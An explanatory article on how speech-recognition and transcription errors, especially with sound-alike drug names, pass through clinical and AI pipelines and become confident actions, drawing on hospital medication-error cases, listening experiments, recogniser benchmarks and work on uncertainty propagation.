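# How perception errors become confident actions in multi-stage AI pipelines

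## From a misheard word to a wrong order

Many AI systems are pipelines, chains of models or people in which each stage works on the output of the one before. One model turns speech, an image or a scan into text, and another uses the text to do something, such as file a note or place an order. When the earlier model gets a word wrong, the later one usually receives a fluent sentence with no sign that any of it is doubtful, and acts on it. Hospitals faced such errors long before they had AI, because doctors gave orders aloud for other people to write down, and many drug names sound alike.

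ECRI's *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?* is the online version of a 2024 newsletter article by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that collects reports of medication errors. It describes a recent case in which a hospital pharmacist received an order for procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug, at 50 mg by mouth once a day. The patient's record showed no cancer and no visit from an oncologist, so the pharmacist rang the prescriber to ask what the drug was for. The prescriber had entered the order by voice and had wanted prochlorperazine, a drug for nausea. He cancelled the order and replaced it with 5 mg of prochlorperazine, given into a vein as needed.

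After he spoke, the software displayed a list of medications, and he picked the wrong one, together with its "order sentence" (a ready-made line with the dose, route and schedule). There is no record of which name he dictated, and nobody knows whether the software misheard him. He may have said the right name and clicked on the wrong line in a list that offered both drugs. The recogniser may have got the name wrong and he failed to notice, or he may have misspoken. ISMP's account is consistent with all three explanations.

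The prescriber had changed the drug, dose, route and schedule with one click, so the order probably contained no mismatch to catch anyone's eye. To spot the error, the pharmacist needed information from outside the order. The pharmacist also had no special reason to suspect a sound-alike name, because the hospital had only recently let prescribers order by voice, and neither this pharmacist nor the one in charge of medication safety knew about it. The hospital did expect prescribers to review dictated orders before signing them, but that check failed in this case.

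In an older and much worse case, nobody caught the error. In 2008 a 59-year-old woman with diabetes left an Alabama hospital after treatment for a clogged dialysis port, and soon afterwards entered a rehabilitation facility. Her doctor had dictated a discharge summary that included 8 units of Levemir, a brand of insulin, but the typed version said 80. *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal*, by Rubin, Russell and Cohn, explains how the wrong dose reached her admission order. The hospital's US transcription company had passed the work to subcontractors in India, and the doctor had not checked or signed the typed summary. A nurse preparing the transfer needed the original medication form, but the records department was still scanning it, so the nurse copied the medication from the unsigned summary onto an admission order the doctor had already signed.

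From that moment the 80 units looked like a valid order. Neither the nurse nor anyone at the rehabilitation facility questioned the dose. The patient's heart stopped after the injection, and she died eight days later without regaining consciousness. A jury awarded her family $140 million.

Who, or what, first wrote "80"? The accounts disagree:

- AHDI (2013), the professional association for medical transcription, traced the error to a speech recognition engine. Some of its leaders had advised or testified in the case.
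- Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards*, which relies heavily on the family's lawyer, has a human transcriptionist mishearing the doctor.
- The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has told it both ways. According to the Joint Commission's *Transcription translates to patient risk* (2015), the dictation went abroad "for transcription". In an update, the Joint Commission (2022) changed this to "for editing" and classed the case as speech recognition with a human editor behind it.
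- Associated Press' *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012) has the doctor dictating by phone and the words then "computerized and relayed to India", which could mean either.

AHDI's people were close to the evidence, but an association of transcriptionists has some interest in blaming the machine, just as the lawyer had an interest in blaming cheap labour. The case is therefore weak evidence about how speech software fails, but much better evidence about what happens to a wrong number afterwards, because the accounts largely agree on that part.

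### The stages of a pipeline

Both errors passed through the same four steps: perceiving the sound, transcribing it into words, interpreting the words as a request, and acting on the request. In the procarbazine case, the software perceived the sound and transcribed it into candidate names, the prescriber settled the interpretation by clicking on one, and the hospital's ordering system sent the result to the pharmacy. In the insulin case, the nurse interpreted a line in a summary as a medication order, and the staff of another institution acted on it.

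A handoff is the point where one stage passes its output to the next. Stages before it are upstream, and stages after it are downstream. Information goes missing at handoffs. When the typed summary went back to the Alabama hospital, the nurse had a number but not the doctor's voice saying it. When the nurse copied that number onto a signed form, the rehabilitation staff did not get the one remaining warning, that no doctor had approved the summary. The number never changed after the first mistake, but it looked more official with each handoff.

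Later safety checks can add to the problem. Many hospitals have nurses scan a barcode on each dose before giving it. The scan compares the package with the order, so it can catch errors made after the order but not earlier ones. If the order is for the wrong drug, the scan confirms that drug. A commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, adds that the scan may reassure a nurse who had wondered why the drug was chosen.

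In an AI pipeline, software takes over some or all of the four steps. Speech recognition (often ASR, for automatic speech recognition) covers the first two: it turns recorded speech into a written transcript. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can then interpret the transcript. To act, the model issues a tool call, a structured command with a function name and arguments that other software carries out. For the procarbazine order, a tool call might look like this:

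`place_order(drug="procarbazine", dose_mg=50, route="oral", schedule="once daily")`

Every field in the command holds exactly one value, so the command can't record that the drug name might have been something else unless the designers add a field for that.

Companies already sell most of this chain to hospitals. In February 2026 Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a feature that listens to the visit, drafts the clinician's note and queues up orders based on the conversation. In the same month Oracle (2026) announced a similar feature that drafts orders for tests and for new and refilled prescriptions. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* says that the software sends each suggested order to the record system, which "matches it to available options for quick placement". This is quite close to the step where the procarbazine order went wrong. These products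 suggest, draft or queue orders for a clinician to deal with, so there is still a person between the transcript and the drug, but there was also one in the procarbazine case.

Ambient scribes, programs that record a medical visit and draft the clinical note from it, have also made mistakes with drug names. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that one scribe in England replaced a prescribed drug with another with a similar name.

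### Measuring errors and doubt

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is word error rate (WER). To compute it, one compares the transcript with what the speaker really said, counts the substituted words (S), the dropped words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

WER gives every word the same weight, which is a problem when errors in a few words pose most of the danger. In one of the Joint Commission's examples of critical errors, a doctor dictated "The patient is on 40 mg of Lasix", and the transcript had 400 mg of the drug, a diuretic. One wrong word in eight gives a WER of 12.5 percent. Another doctor dictated "He had no episodes of unconsciousness en route", and the transcript omitted "no", which also gives a WER of 12.5 percent. Omitting only "The" from the Lasix sentence would give the same score but would be harmless.

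In a 2018 study cited by the Joint Commission, Zhou and colleagues found 7.4 errors per 100 words in dictated documents straight from the software, and 0.4 per 100 after a professional had reviewed them. In a 500-word note, review would cut the errors from 37 to 2, but the reader still wouldn't know where those 2 were. The error rate before review is probably out of date, because recognisers have improved since then.

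A confidence score could in principle help with that. It is a model's estimate of how likely a word or an answer is to be right. The score is useful only as far as it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is actually right. If a recogniser gives a score of 0.9 to a thousand words, about 900 of them should be correct; if only 700 are, the recogniser is overconfident.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated on average but unreliable for the words that matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a recogniser assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of 1,000 words, of which 990 are everyday words and 10 are drug names. It gets 945 of the everyday words and 5 of the drug names right. Its calibration at that score is perfect, because 950 of the 1,000 words are correct, but it gets half the drug names wrong. Anyone relying on confidence scores for drug orders has to check their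 calibration on drug names separately.

Some hospitals have handled doubt more crudely, by adding a disclaimer to the record. One that the Joint Commission quotes warns of sound-alike errors and then instructs the reader, "Read the chart carefully and recognize, using context, where substitutions have occurred." The warning applies equally to every word, so a nurse who reads it learns that something may be wrong but not that the insulin is what needs checking.

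### Why drug names make a good test case

Researchers have long counted pharmacy errors, whereas nobody counts the times a voice assistant books a table at the wrong restaurant. *Auditory Perception of Drug Names*, by Lambert, Dickey and colleagues, uses an estimate from studies in which observers checked what community pharmacies dispensed. It puts wrong-drug errors, in which the patient gets a drug other than the one intended, at 0.13 percent of prescriptions, or about one in 770. With roughly 4 billion outpatient prescriptions a year in the US, that comes to 5.2 million errors, but the paper's abstract gives roughly 4 million, so the total is best taken as several million. *Perception and Memory Experiments Using Drug Names* gives about 5 million for 2009, but it applies the same 0.13 percent to 3.9 billion prescriptions, so it does not independently confirm the estimate.

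*Cognitive tests predict real-world errors*, by Schroeder, Salomon and colleagues, puts the rate of these errors at roughly one per thousand and attributes most of them to names that look or sound alike. That total includes errors made by misreading a label or picking the wrong line on a screen, as well as by mishearing a telephone order, so the 0.13 percent is closer to a ceiling for mishearing in pharmacies than an estimate of it. The figure also comes from people doing their ordinary work, so it doesn't directly measure errors in speech recognition.

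Drug names are also useful for research because the dangerous confusions are already known and listed, which is true in few other fields where people talk to software. A sound-alike pair is two drug names that people easily mistake for each other when they hear them. Lambert and colleagues mention vinblastine and vincristine, and Celebrex and Cerebyx, among others. ISMP has kept a public list of confusable names since 2008, and according to The Hospitalist, an update of the 2019 version added more than 80 pairs. A hospital can therefore test a speech recogniser on such pairs before it lets anyone order by voice. ISMP recommends this in the ECRI article and suggests including clonazepam and clobazam.

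People have been trying to prevent drug-name mix-ups for decades. ECRI's *Adopt strategies to manage look-alike and/or sound-alike medication name mix-ups* advises prescribers to give a drug's full name rather than a shortened one like "nitro". More formal remedies include using capital letters to mark where two names differ, reading a spoken order back to the person who gave it, and checking the drug against the patient's condition. Researchers have tested several of these remedies on working clinicians, so there is evidence about which ones help, and AI pipelines can borrow most of them in some form.

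A pharmacist who suspects a mistake can phone the prescriber even if nobody foresaw that particular mistake, whereas a pipeline can raise a query only if its designers provided for it. To query the procarbazine order, a language model would need access to the patient's record, permission to do something other than place the order, and a way to reach the prescriber. If any of these is missing, the order goes through, however good the model is at pharmacology.

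But people don't reliably use their ability to doubt. The nurse in Alabama and the staff of the rehabilitation facility could have looked up the usual dose or called the doctor, but nobody called. Rubin and colleagues think a quick look at a reference might have prompted a call. The rehabilitation staff had a form signed by a doctor, which gives a busy person very little reason to ask.

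## Why unclear names are heard as familiar ones

People listening on a telephone or in a noisy ward rarely hear every sound of a word, so they fill the gaps with what they expect to hear. The guess is usually right, so they hardly notice they are guessing. When it is wrong, they tend to hear a rare name as a common one that resembles it. Speech recognition software makes the same kind of error for much the same reason.

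Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, describes how this happens. For a spoken drug name, it reads:

P(name | sound) = P(sound | name) × P(name) / P(sound)

P(name) is the prior, the probability of the name before anyone has spoken. For drugs, a reasonable first estimate is how often doctors prescribe each one. P(sound | name) is the fit, the probability of hearing this sound if the speaker said that name. P(name | sound) is the posterior, the probability of the name given the sound. P(sound) is the same for every candidate, so the posterior is proportional to fit times prior. The prior hardly matters on a clear line, where one name fits far better than the rest, but when a bad line makes several names fit about equally well, the one with the highest prior ranks first.

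Human listeners seem to do something similar. *Universal Features in Phonological Neighbor Networks* reports a consensus from decades of research that a sound activates words in memory in proportion to both their similarity to the sound and their prior probability. *Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models* adds that the brain probably approximates Bayes' rule rather than literally calculating it. An approximation would still favor common words.

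### Names and their neighbours

A word's neighbours are the words that sound like it. The psychologist Paul Luce built a theory of hearing around them, the neighbourhood activation model, and Lambert, Luce and colleagues (2005), in *Frequency and Neighborhood Effects on Auditory Perception of Drug Names in Noise*, adapted it to drugs. The model gives the probability that a listener correctly identifies a name:

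P(correct) = (fit of the name × its frequency) / (fit of the name × its frequency + the sum of fit × frequency over all its neighbours)

The fit of Prozac to itself is the product of the probabilities of hearing each of its sounds correctly. The fit of a neighbour such as Prilosec is the product of the probabilities of mistaking each sound in Prozac for the matching sound in Prilosec, once the two names are lined up. These probabilities, including the probability of missing a sound altogether, come from earlier listening experiments. A name is therefore hard to recognise if its sounds are easy to mishear, if it is rare, or if it has many close or common neighbours.

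The team calculated this score for 5,864 one-word drug names, using the 50 nearest neighbours of each. Most names scored well, but a second cluster scored very badly. Some of these were only spelling variants of one name, such as Refresh and Rephresh. Others, such as Vivox, Zyvox and Vioxx, had many close neighbours.

Luce had developed the model on English words of one or two syllables, but US drug names average three syllables for brands and four for generics. The figures for misheard sounds came from single syllables played in white noise. It was quite possible that the model would fail on real drug names in a more realistic setting.

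### Testing clinicians in noise

Lambert and colleagues recruited clinicians at three professional meetings in 2005, and lay people around Cleveland State University. The main analysis covered 62 pharmacists, 74 family physicians, 70 nurses and 43 lay people. Each participant heard the same 197 brand and generic drug names, recorded by a trained phonetician, and repeated each one aloud.

To imitate a telephone, the researchers removed frequencies below 300 Hz and above 3,000 Hz from the recordings. They played the names at 63, 68 or 73 decibels over a babble of 20 voices at 65 decibels. Ten of the lay people heard no babble. A phonetician then transcribed the answers sound by sound and accepted legitimate variations in pronunciation.

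Physicians got 16 percent of the names right at the worst noise level, 37 percent at the middle one and 50 percent at the best. The researchers deliberately used heavy noise and many rare names because they wanted a large collection of errors to study. Pharmacists told them that the task resembled their daily struggle to make out drug names, but that it was quite difficult and the noise was somewhat different. The experiment therefore shows which names people mishear and what they hear instead, but not how often pharmacists mishear real telephone orders.

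| Group | Names right | Errors that were another real drug name | Of these, share that went to a more prescribed drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 39.1% | 24.0% | 91.9% |
| Physicians | 34.5% | 14.7% | 90.6% |
| Nurses | 29.0% | 13.0% | 90.5% |
| Lay people | 29.5% | 4.8% | 73.6% |

The last column covers only the errors for which the researchers knew how often doctors prescribed the substituted drug.

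Participants heard the most familiar names correctly about three times as often as the least familiar, based on familiarity ratings they gave after the listening task. No physician identified sutilains or sparfloxacin, while hardly any missed hydrochlorothiazide or Zithromax. Similar neighbours also lowered accuracy, especially if doctors prescribed them often, but less than noise and unfamiliarity did. *Listen carefully* (Lambert, Dickey and colleagues, 2010), the journal version of the study, reported that neighbours reduced accuracy only for clinicians. This makes sense, since lay people can hardly mistake a name for that of a drug they have never heard of.

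Most wrong answers were garbled names that belong to no drug. A substitution error, in which the listener reports a different real name from the one spoken, is more dangerous because the answer looks perfectly good. Physicians made 1,408 of them in 14,578 answers, or 9.66 percent of all answers and 14.74 percent of the wrong ones. (The running text of the study puts them at about one in ten errors, but its table shows that this is the share of all answers.)

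Pharmacists got the most names right, but their errors were also the most likely to be other real drug names. Their knowledge of drugs helped them recognise more names and also gave them more real names to guess when they were unsure. So a more expert listener makes fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors are hard to spot.

Where the researchers knew the frequency of the substituted name, 90.6 percent of physicians' substitution errors replaced the drug they heard with a more prescribed one. On average, the reported drug was prescribed 186 times as often as the one they heard. This average is a geometric mean over errors in both directions, so a few extreme pairs don't dominate it. When one drug was more than about a thousand times as common as the other, nearly every error replaced the rarer drug with the more common one. Errors that favored the less prescribed drug mostly involved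 drugs closer in frequency, with a typical ratio of 25.

The 90.6 percent figure probably overstates the pull towards common names. The researchers had no prescribing figures for the substituted drug in 433 of the 1,408 errors, and a drug missing from the databases is likely to be rare. If in all 433 cases the substituted drug was rarer than the one spoken, the share drops to 63 percent. The list also deliberately included many rare names, and even a random substitution for a rare name would often be a more common one. Neither point affects the finding that listeners identify familiar names more accurately.

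The procarbazine order doesn't fit this pattern, because the prescriber wanted a common nausea drug and the order was for a rare chemotherapy drug. This is weak evidence that he clicked on the wrong line rather than that the software misheard him, though common names are sometimes misheard as rarer ones.

Scores on artificial tasks like this one can partly predict errors in pharmacies. In *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates*, Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) gave 37 pharmacists and technicians tests on 77 drug names and compared the results with error rates from a US pharmacy chain. The correlation was 0.50, so the laboratory scores account for about a quarter of the variation between names in the (log-adjusted) pharmacy rates. The tests covered reading and memory as well as hearing, so they don't show how much hearing alone contributes.

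### A good guess that fails every patient who needs the rare drug

An invented example shows how strong the pull of a common name can be. Suppose that doctors prescribe drug C 186 times as often as drug R, and that the names sound alike. A pharmacist takes an order on a bad line. The sound favours R by 20 to 1, meaning that it would be 20 times as likely if the caller had said R as if the caller had said C. If no other drug is in the running, Bayes' rule gives:

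odds of R against C = 20 × 1/186 ≈ 0.11

P(R) = 20 / (20 + 186) ≈ 0.10

Although the sound strongly favours R, the probability that the caller meant R is only about 10 percent.

Suppose the pharmacist takes 18,700 calls, 18,600 for C and 100 for R, and hears this blurred sound in 1% of the calls for C and 20% of the calls for R. That makes 186 calls for C and 20 for R in which the pharmacist hears the same sound. Answering "C" every time is right in 186 of those 206 cases, and no other rule based on the sound alone gets more of them right. But all 20 errors fall on patients who needed R.

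The listener in this example reasons correctly, and "C" is the most probable answer. The problem arises if the pharmacist writes down only "C", because the record then omits the 10 percent chance of R. The result also depends on using the right prior. In a specialist clinic that orders both drugs equally often, the same sound would make R about 95 percent likely (20/21). A listener who applied national prescribing rates there would badly underestimate the chance of R.

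### How recognisers weigh sound against expectation

Speech recognisers also combine how well words fit the sound with how probable they are as text. In older systems, an acoustic model scored how well candidate words matched the audio, and a separate language model scored how likely those words were to occur together. The system chose the transcript with the best combined score, which is a direct application of Bayes' rule.

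Zhou and Li (2025), in *Improving Contextual ASR via Multi-grained Fusion with Large Language Models*, use a modern version in which the two scores are still easy to see. Their system writes a transcript one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, OpenAI's recogniser Whisper scores every possible next token, using the audio and the text so far. A large language model, which has no access to the audio, scores the same tokens using the text so far and a list of names likely to come up. The system then adds the two:

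combined score = audio-based score + weight × language model score

The scores behave like logarithms of probabilities, so adding them corresponds to multiplying how well a word fits the sound by its prior probability in written text. The weight on the prior rises as the recogniser becomes less certain, and is always at least one half. So the harder a name is to distinguish by sound, the more the choice depends on what usually comes next in written text.

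This can favour a rare name if the system is set up to expect it. Zhou and Li put names such as a phone's contacts on the list, which in effect raises their prior. Without such help, recognisers often have trouble with proper nouns and names specific to one user. A rare drug name seldom occurs in the training text, which lowers its prior, or in the training recordings, which gives the system few chances to learn what it sounds like.

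In many current recognisers, expectations about text are built into the same network that interprets the sound, so there is no separate language model whose weight a designer could turn down. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), for example, describes the part of Whisper that writes the text as a language model conditioned on the audio.

This also helps to explain why so many recognition errors are real, well-spelled words. The software assembles its output from pieces of text in orders that were common in its training data, where correctly spelled words vastly outnumber garbled ones. When physicians in the noise experiment missed a name, they usually gave a garbled answer that would have made a pharmacist ask again, whereas a recogniser is more likely to produce something that reads well.

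Recognisers do sometimes produce nonsense. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, found that one system wrote the antibiotic flucloxacillin as "flucocytosine", which is not a drug. They then passed the transcripts through the language model GPT-5, which restored the right name from the context but also changed "malformation" to "malignant" in one case. A correction stage like this makes the transcript more accurate overall, but it also removes misspellings that might have alerted a reader, and any error it leaves or adds is likely to read smoothly.

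### How recognisers do on medical names

In an independent test by O'Kane and colleagues, at King's College London and other institutions, one person read 100 surgical case reports aloud in a controlled setting, and the team put the recordings through eight systems. Even in these easy conditions, Dragon Medical One, Microsoft's dictation product for doctors, turned "esomeprazole 40 mg", a drug for stomach acid, into "Xarelto 40 mg", a blood thinner. It also turned "sleeve gastrectomy", an operation on the stomach, into "vasectomy". More generally, the team saw systems replace clinical terms with more probable general words that sounded similar.

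The table gives each system's median word error rate in percent, calculated separately for medical terms and for other words.

| System | Medical terms | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 24.0 | 16.6 |
| Whisper | 21.5 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 19.4 | 9.6 |
| Tortus | 19.4 | 12.7 |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 13.1 | 10.0 |
| Dragon Medical One | 10.7 | 14.6 |
| Heidi Health | 5.7 | 5.8 |
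| GPT-4o Transcribe with GPT-5 correction | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Five of the eight systems did worse on medical terms than on everyday language, and two showed no real difference. Dragon did better on medical terms, which fits its training for medical dictation, since a bias towards medical words helps a system recognise them but makes it miss more of the others. Yet Dragon also made the Xarelto error. A general bias towards medical words doesn't help much in choosing between two drugs, and may even make a wrong drug name more likely. Of the 53 errors across all systems that could have caused severe harm or death, 21 concerned a drug or its dose.

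Esomeprazole and Xarelto do not sound much alike, so a hospital that tested only known sound-alike pairs could easily miss this error. Human listeners showed a similar pattern in the noise experiment, where the names they substituted resembled the spoken ones less as the babble got louder.

*MedWER* (2026), by Behling of the company Nordis Tech, compares errors on a fixed list of medical terms with overall errors, using public recordings. On accented English speech rich in drug names, general-purpose recognisers had an error rate on medical terms 7.8 to 10.3 percentage points above their overall rate. For MedASR, a recogniser trained on physicians' dictation, the gap was only 0.7 points. The general-purpose models were small and ran with the simplest settings, so the gap is more informative than the error rates themselves.

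Results from several other tests point the same way:

- On a test of confusable medical terms, *MedAstra* (2026) reports that ordinary transcripts got 71.6 percent of the terms right but recovered only 58.9 percent of the rare ones.
- In recordings of home nursing visits, *Decoding disparities* found that Amazon's medical recogniser got 46 percent of medical proper nouns wrong, and its general one 61 percent.
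- A review of clinical speech recognition, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, cites work in which systems almost never transcribed names such as metoprolol succinate correctly.

*The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) is an exception. It tested recognisers on several accents, and medical terms appeared easier to transcribe than other words, though it cautions that its measure may not reflect the clinical impact of the errors. One possible reason is that many medical terms are long, distinctive and fairly common, and the neighbourhood model predicts that such words are easy to recognise. Physicians rarely missed hydrochlorothiazide, for example, even in noise.

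Tests of consumer voice assistants show how fast such results go out of date. Palanica, Thommandram and colleagues (2019), in *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, played recordings of 46 people naming the 50 most dispensed US drugs to three assistants. Amazon's Alexa recognized 45.5 percent of the generic names, Apple's Siri 51.2 percent and Google Assistant 84.3 percent. Two years later, Palanica and Fossat (2021), in *Medication Name Comprehension of Intelligent Virtual Assistants*, repeated the test with the same recordings. Alexa's score rose to 66.7 percent and Siri's to 75.0 percent, while Google's did not change. Both teams worked at a health marketing company. A more important limitation is that the tests covered only the 50 most dispensed drugs, and a system could do well on all of them while turning rarer names into one of the 50.

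Neither O'Kane and colleagues nor Behling counted how often the wrong drug in a recogniser's output was more common than the right one, so their tests don't show how strongly recognisers are biased towards common drug names. The design of recognisers gives good reason to expect the same bias that Lambert and colleagues found in people. Recognisers also replace clinical terms with more probable words, which supports this expectation. One could measure the bias by playing recordings of rare drug names to a recogniser and looking up how often doctors prescribe each wrong drug in the output.

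Someone can also exploit predictable confusions by registering a service under a name that sounds like a better-known one. *SkillFence* (2022) points out that more accurate recognition cannot separate two names that sound identical. *SkillVet* (2021) found that in most English-speaking markets for Alexa's voice apps, 6 to 8 percent of names were extremely close to another registered name.

### Text written over silence and noise

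Silence is the extreme case of a poor signal. If the audio contains no speech, no sentence fits it better than any other, so the choice between them depends only on the prior. The correct transcript is empty, but a recogniser may output a sentence anyway. Researchers call such invented text a hallucination.

Zolkepli measured how often Whisper large-v3, which users download about 4.6 million times a month from one site, writes words for audio without speech. It did so for 61.9 percent of 42 clips of room tone, 97.0 percent of 600 music clips and 89.9 percent of 1,168 clips of other sounds. The invented words are typically stock phrases such as "thank you for watching", which a person might well say at the end of a video.

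Whisper has a built-in filter that discards the text if the estimated probability of "no speech" is high enough. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, left the filter on at its default setting. Whisper large-v3 still produced text for 44 percent of clips in a collection of environmental sounds and 76 percent in a collection of city noises. The filter is not an independent check, because its estimate comes from the same part of Whisper that writes the text.

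Published rates vary widely even for the same model and recordings. For the same city noises, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports 95 percent for large-v3 and 67 percent for the small version of Whisper, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report 12 percent for the small version. Part of the variation comes from what people count. Zolkepli's 61.9 percent for room tone covers only outputs that contain words, and it rises to 100 percent if a lone full stop also counts. The filter and other settings also affect the rate, so a single rate means little without these details.

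Recognisers newer than Whisper also have this problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, four of them invented text for 25 to 36 percent of files that contained only noise.

These tests use audio with no speech, and the rates are much lower for ordinary dictation. Koenecke and colleagues, whose 2024 study Zolkepli summarises, used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips of speech and found whole invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1 percent of the transcripts. About 38 percent of the inventions were harmful, for example by adding violence or claiming a false authority. The rate was higher for speakers with long pauses, a symptom of the language disorder aphasia.

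How often a system invents text also depends heavily on the product. In a 2025 test on dictated dental records, *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, an older version of Whisper invented text in 28.5 percent of transcripts, while none of the nine other systems did so in more than 0.5 percent. In the King's College test, Whisper invented text in 5 of 100 transcripts, Heidi Health in one, and the other six systems in none. Zero in 100 is encouraging but compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

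Training a recogniser to stay quiet when no one is speaking can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli examined a version of Whisper that other developers had trained on audio without speech. It wrote words for only 9.3 percent of the non-speech sounds, but it recovered just 41.1 percent of spoken phrases, against 69.8 percent for an original model. The training had given it a general bias against writing anything, and that bias is also a prior that overrides weak evidence.

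Zolkepli's remedy was to train models on audio without speech and on recordings in which a synthetic voice says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best model wrote words for 2.4 percent of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7 percent of spoken phrases. On real recordings without any voice, it still wrote words 47.8 percent of the time.

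## What is lost when only one answer is passed on

A recogniser compares many possible transcripts before it outputs one. A common method, beam search, keeps a short list of partial transcripts, extends each by one token, scores the results and drops all but the best few. At the end of a blurred recording, the list might hold "start C" with a probability of 0.90 and "start R" with 0.10. The software then outputs only the words "start C", so the next stage doesn't receive "start R" or either probability. An answer passed on without its alternatives is called a single-best output.

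This usually works, because the top candidate is right more often than any other. The trouble starts when a later stage has to judge whether an action is safe. The correct calculation is:

P(action right | sound) = sum over transcripts t of P(t | sound) × P(action right | t)

Here t stands for something the speaker may have said. The first factor is the probability that the speaker said it, given the sound. The second is the probability that the action is right if the speaker did say it. (The formula assumes that the sound matters only through the words, so it ignores things like a sarcastic tone.)

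A pipeline that passes on one transcript in effect sets the first factor to 1 for that transcript and to 0 for every other. Suppose the language model proposes an order for drug C, and that such an order is right 99 percent of the time when the doctor really said "C". If the doctor said "R", the order is wrong. For the blurred recording, the full sum gives:

P(action right | sound) = 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0 ≈ 0.89

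The language model receives only "start C" and outputs a confidence of 0.99. This is perfectly calibrated for correct transcripts, so if developers test the model on those, 99 percent of its orders for C will be right. But on recordings like this one, 11 percent of them will be wrong.

The gap can be much wider. In the specialist clinic from the earlier example, the same sound means C only about 5 percent of the time. A recogniser that uses national prescribing rates would still output "C" there, and the language model would assign 0.99 confidence to an order that is nearly always wrong.

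### What later stages can recover

According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. A transcript made only from a recording can't contain more information about what the speaker said than the recording does, and further work on the transcript can't change that.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, turns this into a quantity, the acoustic surplus:

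acoustic surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the right answer to the task. I(A; Y) is the mutual information between audio and answer, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality guarantees the surplus is never negative. If it is close to zero, the transcript has kept nearly everything that matters for the task, even if it contains errors. If it is large, later stages lack information they cannot work out from the text.

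They can still bring in evidence of their own, such as the patient's record. But how much that evidence helps depends on what reaches them, as the example of drugs C and R shows. Put a recogniser in the pharmacist's place, with odds of 20 to 186 for R against C after the blurred sound. Now suppose the record favours R by 50 to 1, meaning that one would be 50 times as likely to find such a record for a patient who needs R as for one who needs C. If both candidates arrive with their scores, the next stage can calculate:

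odds of R against C = 20/186 × 50 ≈ 5.4

P(R) = 1,000 / 1,186 ≈ 0.84

So the record raises R from about 10 percent to 84 percent, and the right drug wins.

If only "C" arrives, a model that treats the transcript as certain gives R a starting probability of zero, and no record can raise it. At most, the record can make C look odd for this patient. A better model would allow for the chance that the recogniser was wrong, but even an ideal one would do badly. In the earlier example, 18,600 calls were for C, and 20 calls for R were blurred enough to come out as "C". If the recogniser gets all the clear calls right, it writes "C" 18,620 times and is wrong in 20 of them. Because the transcript looks the same whether the call was clear or blurred, the later model has to apply that average error rate of 20 in 18,620 to every "C" it receives.

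| What reaches the later stage | P(R) before the record | P(R) after a record favouring R by 50 to 1 | Record needed to make R as likely as C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both candidates with scores | 10% | 84% | 9.3 to 1 |
| Only "C", with known error rates | 0.1% | 5% | 930 to 1 |

The ideal model could reasonably query the order when the chance of an error is 5 percent, but 19 of every 20 such queries would be unnecessary. To overturn the transcript, it would need evidence 100 times as strong as it would if it had received both candidates. Testing the model on real transcripts instead of clean text wouldn't solve this, because the model would only learn that "C" is wrong about once in 930 times.

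### Inheriting doubt and estimating it afterwards

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same loss in chains of language models. An early stage makes an uncertain choice, and the handoff turns it into a search query, a tool call or another output that looks finished. Because it looks finished, later stages give it too much weight. The researchers call this process confidence laundering.

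They distinguish two ways for a later stage to treat such a choice with caution. It can inherit the uncertainty, if the earlier stage passes on some record of it, or it can re-estimate the uncertainty from what it receives. To show the difference, they imagine a system choosing among three search queries. The system gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another, but sends the first query both times. Any doubt score that a later stage computes from the query alone must therefore be the same in both cases.

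This argument is correct, but it applies only to a stage that receives only the query. Real stages often receive more information, and re-estimating can then help, as it did when the record raised R from 0.1 to 5 percent.

Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a small language model, Qwen-1.5B, used web search to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several sources. The model answered each question 20 times, and the team labelled a question "uncertain" if the answers varied a lot in meaning. A second program then tried to identify the uncertain questions from what the first model passed on. The scores below give the probability that the program ranks a random uncertain question above a random stable one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

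| What the second program received | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer | 0.618 |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 |
| The answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 |
| The answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 |

The answer alone is a poor indicator of how unstable it was, which supports the main claim. Shi and colleagues go further and argue that a single number carries too little information, so systems should pass on part of the model's internal state. The experiment is weak evidence for this. The team labeled a question "uncertain" when the spread of its 20 answers exceeded a threshold, so that spread, itself a single number, would have identified the uncertain questions perfectly. The score they passed on was evidently a worse measure. The test also measured instability rather than error, so a model that gives the same wrong answer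 20 times counts as certain.

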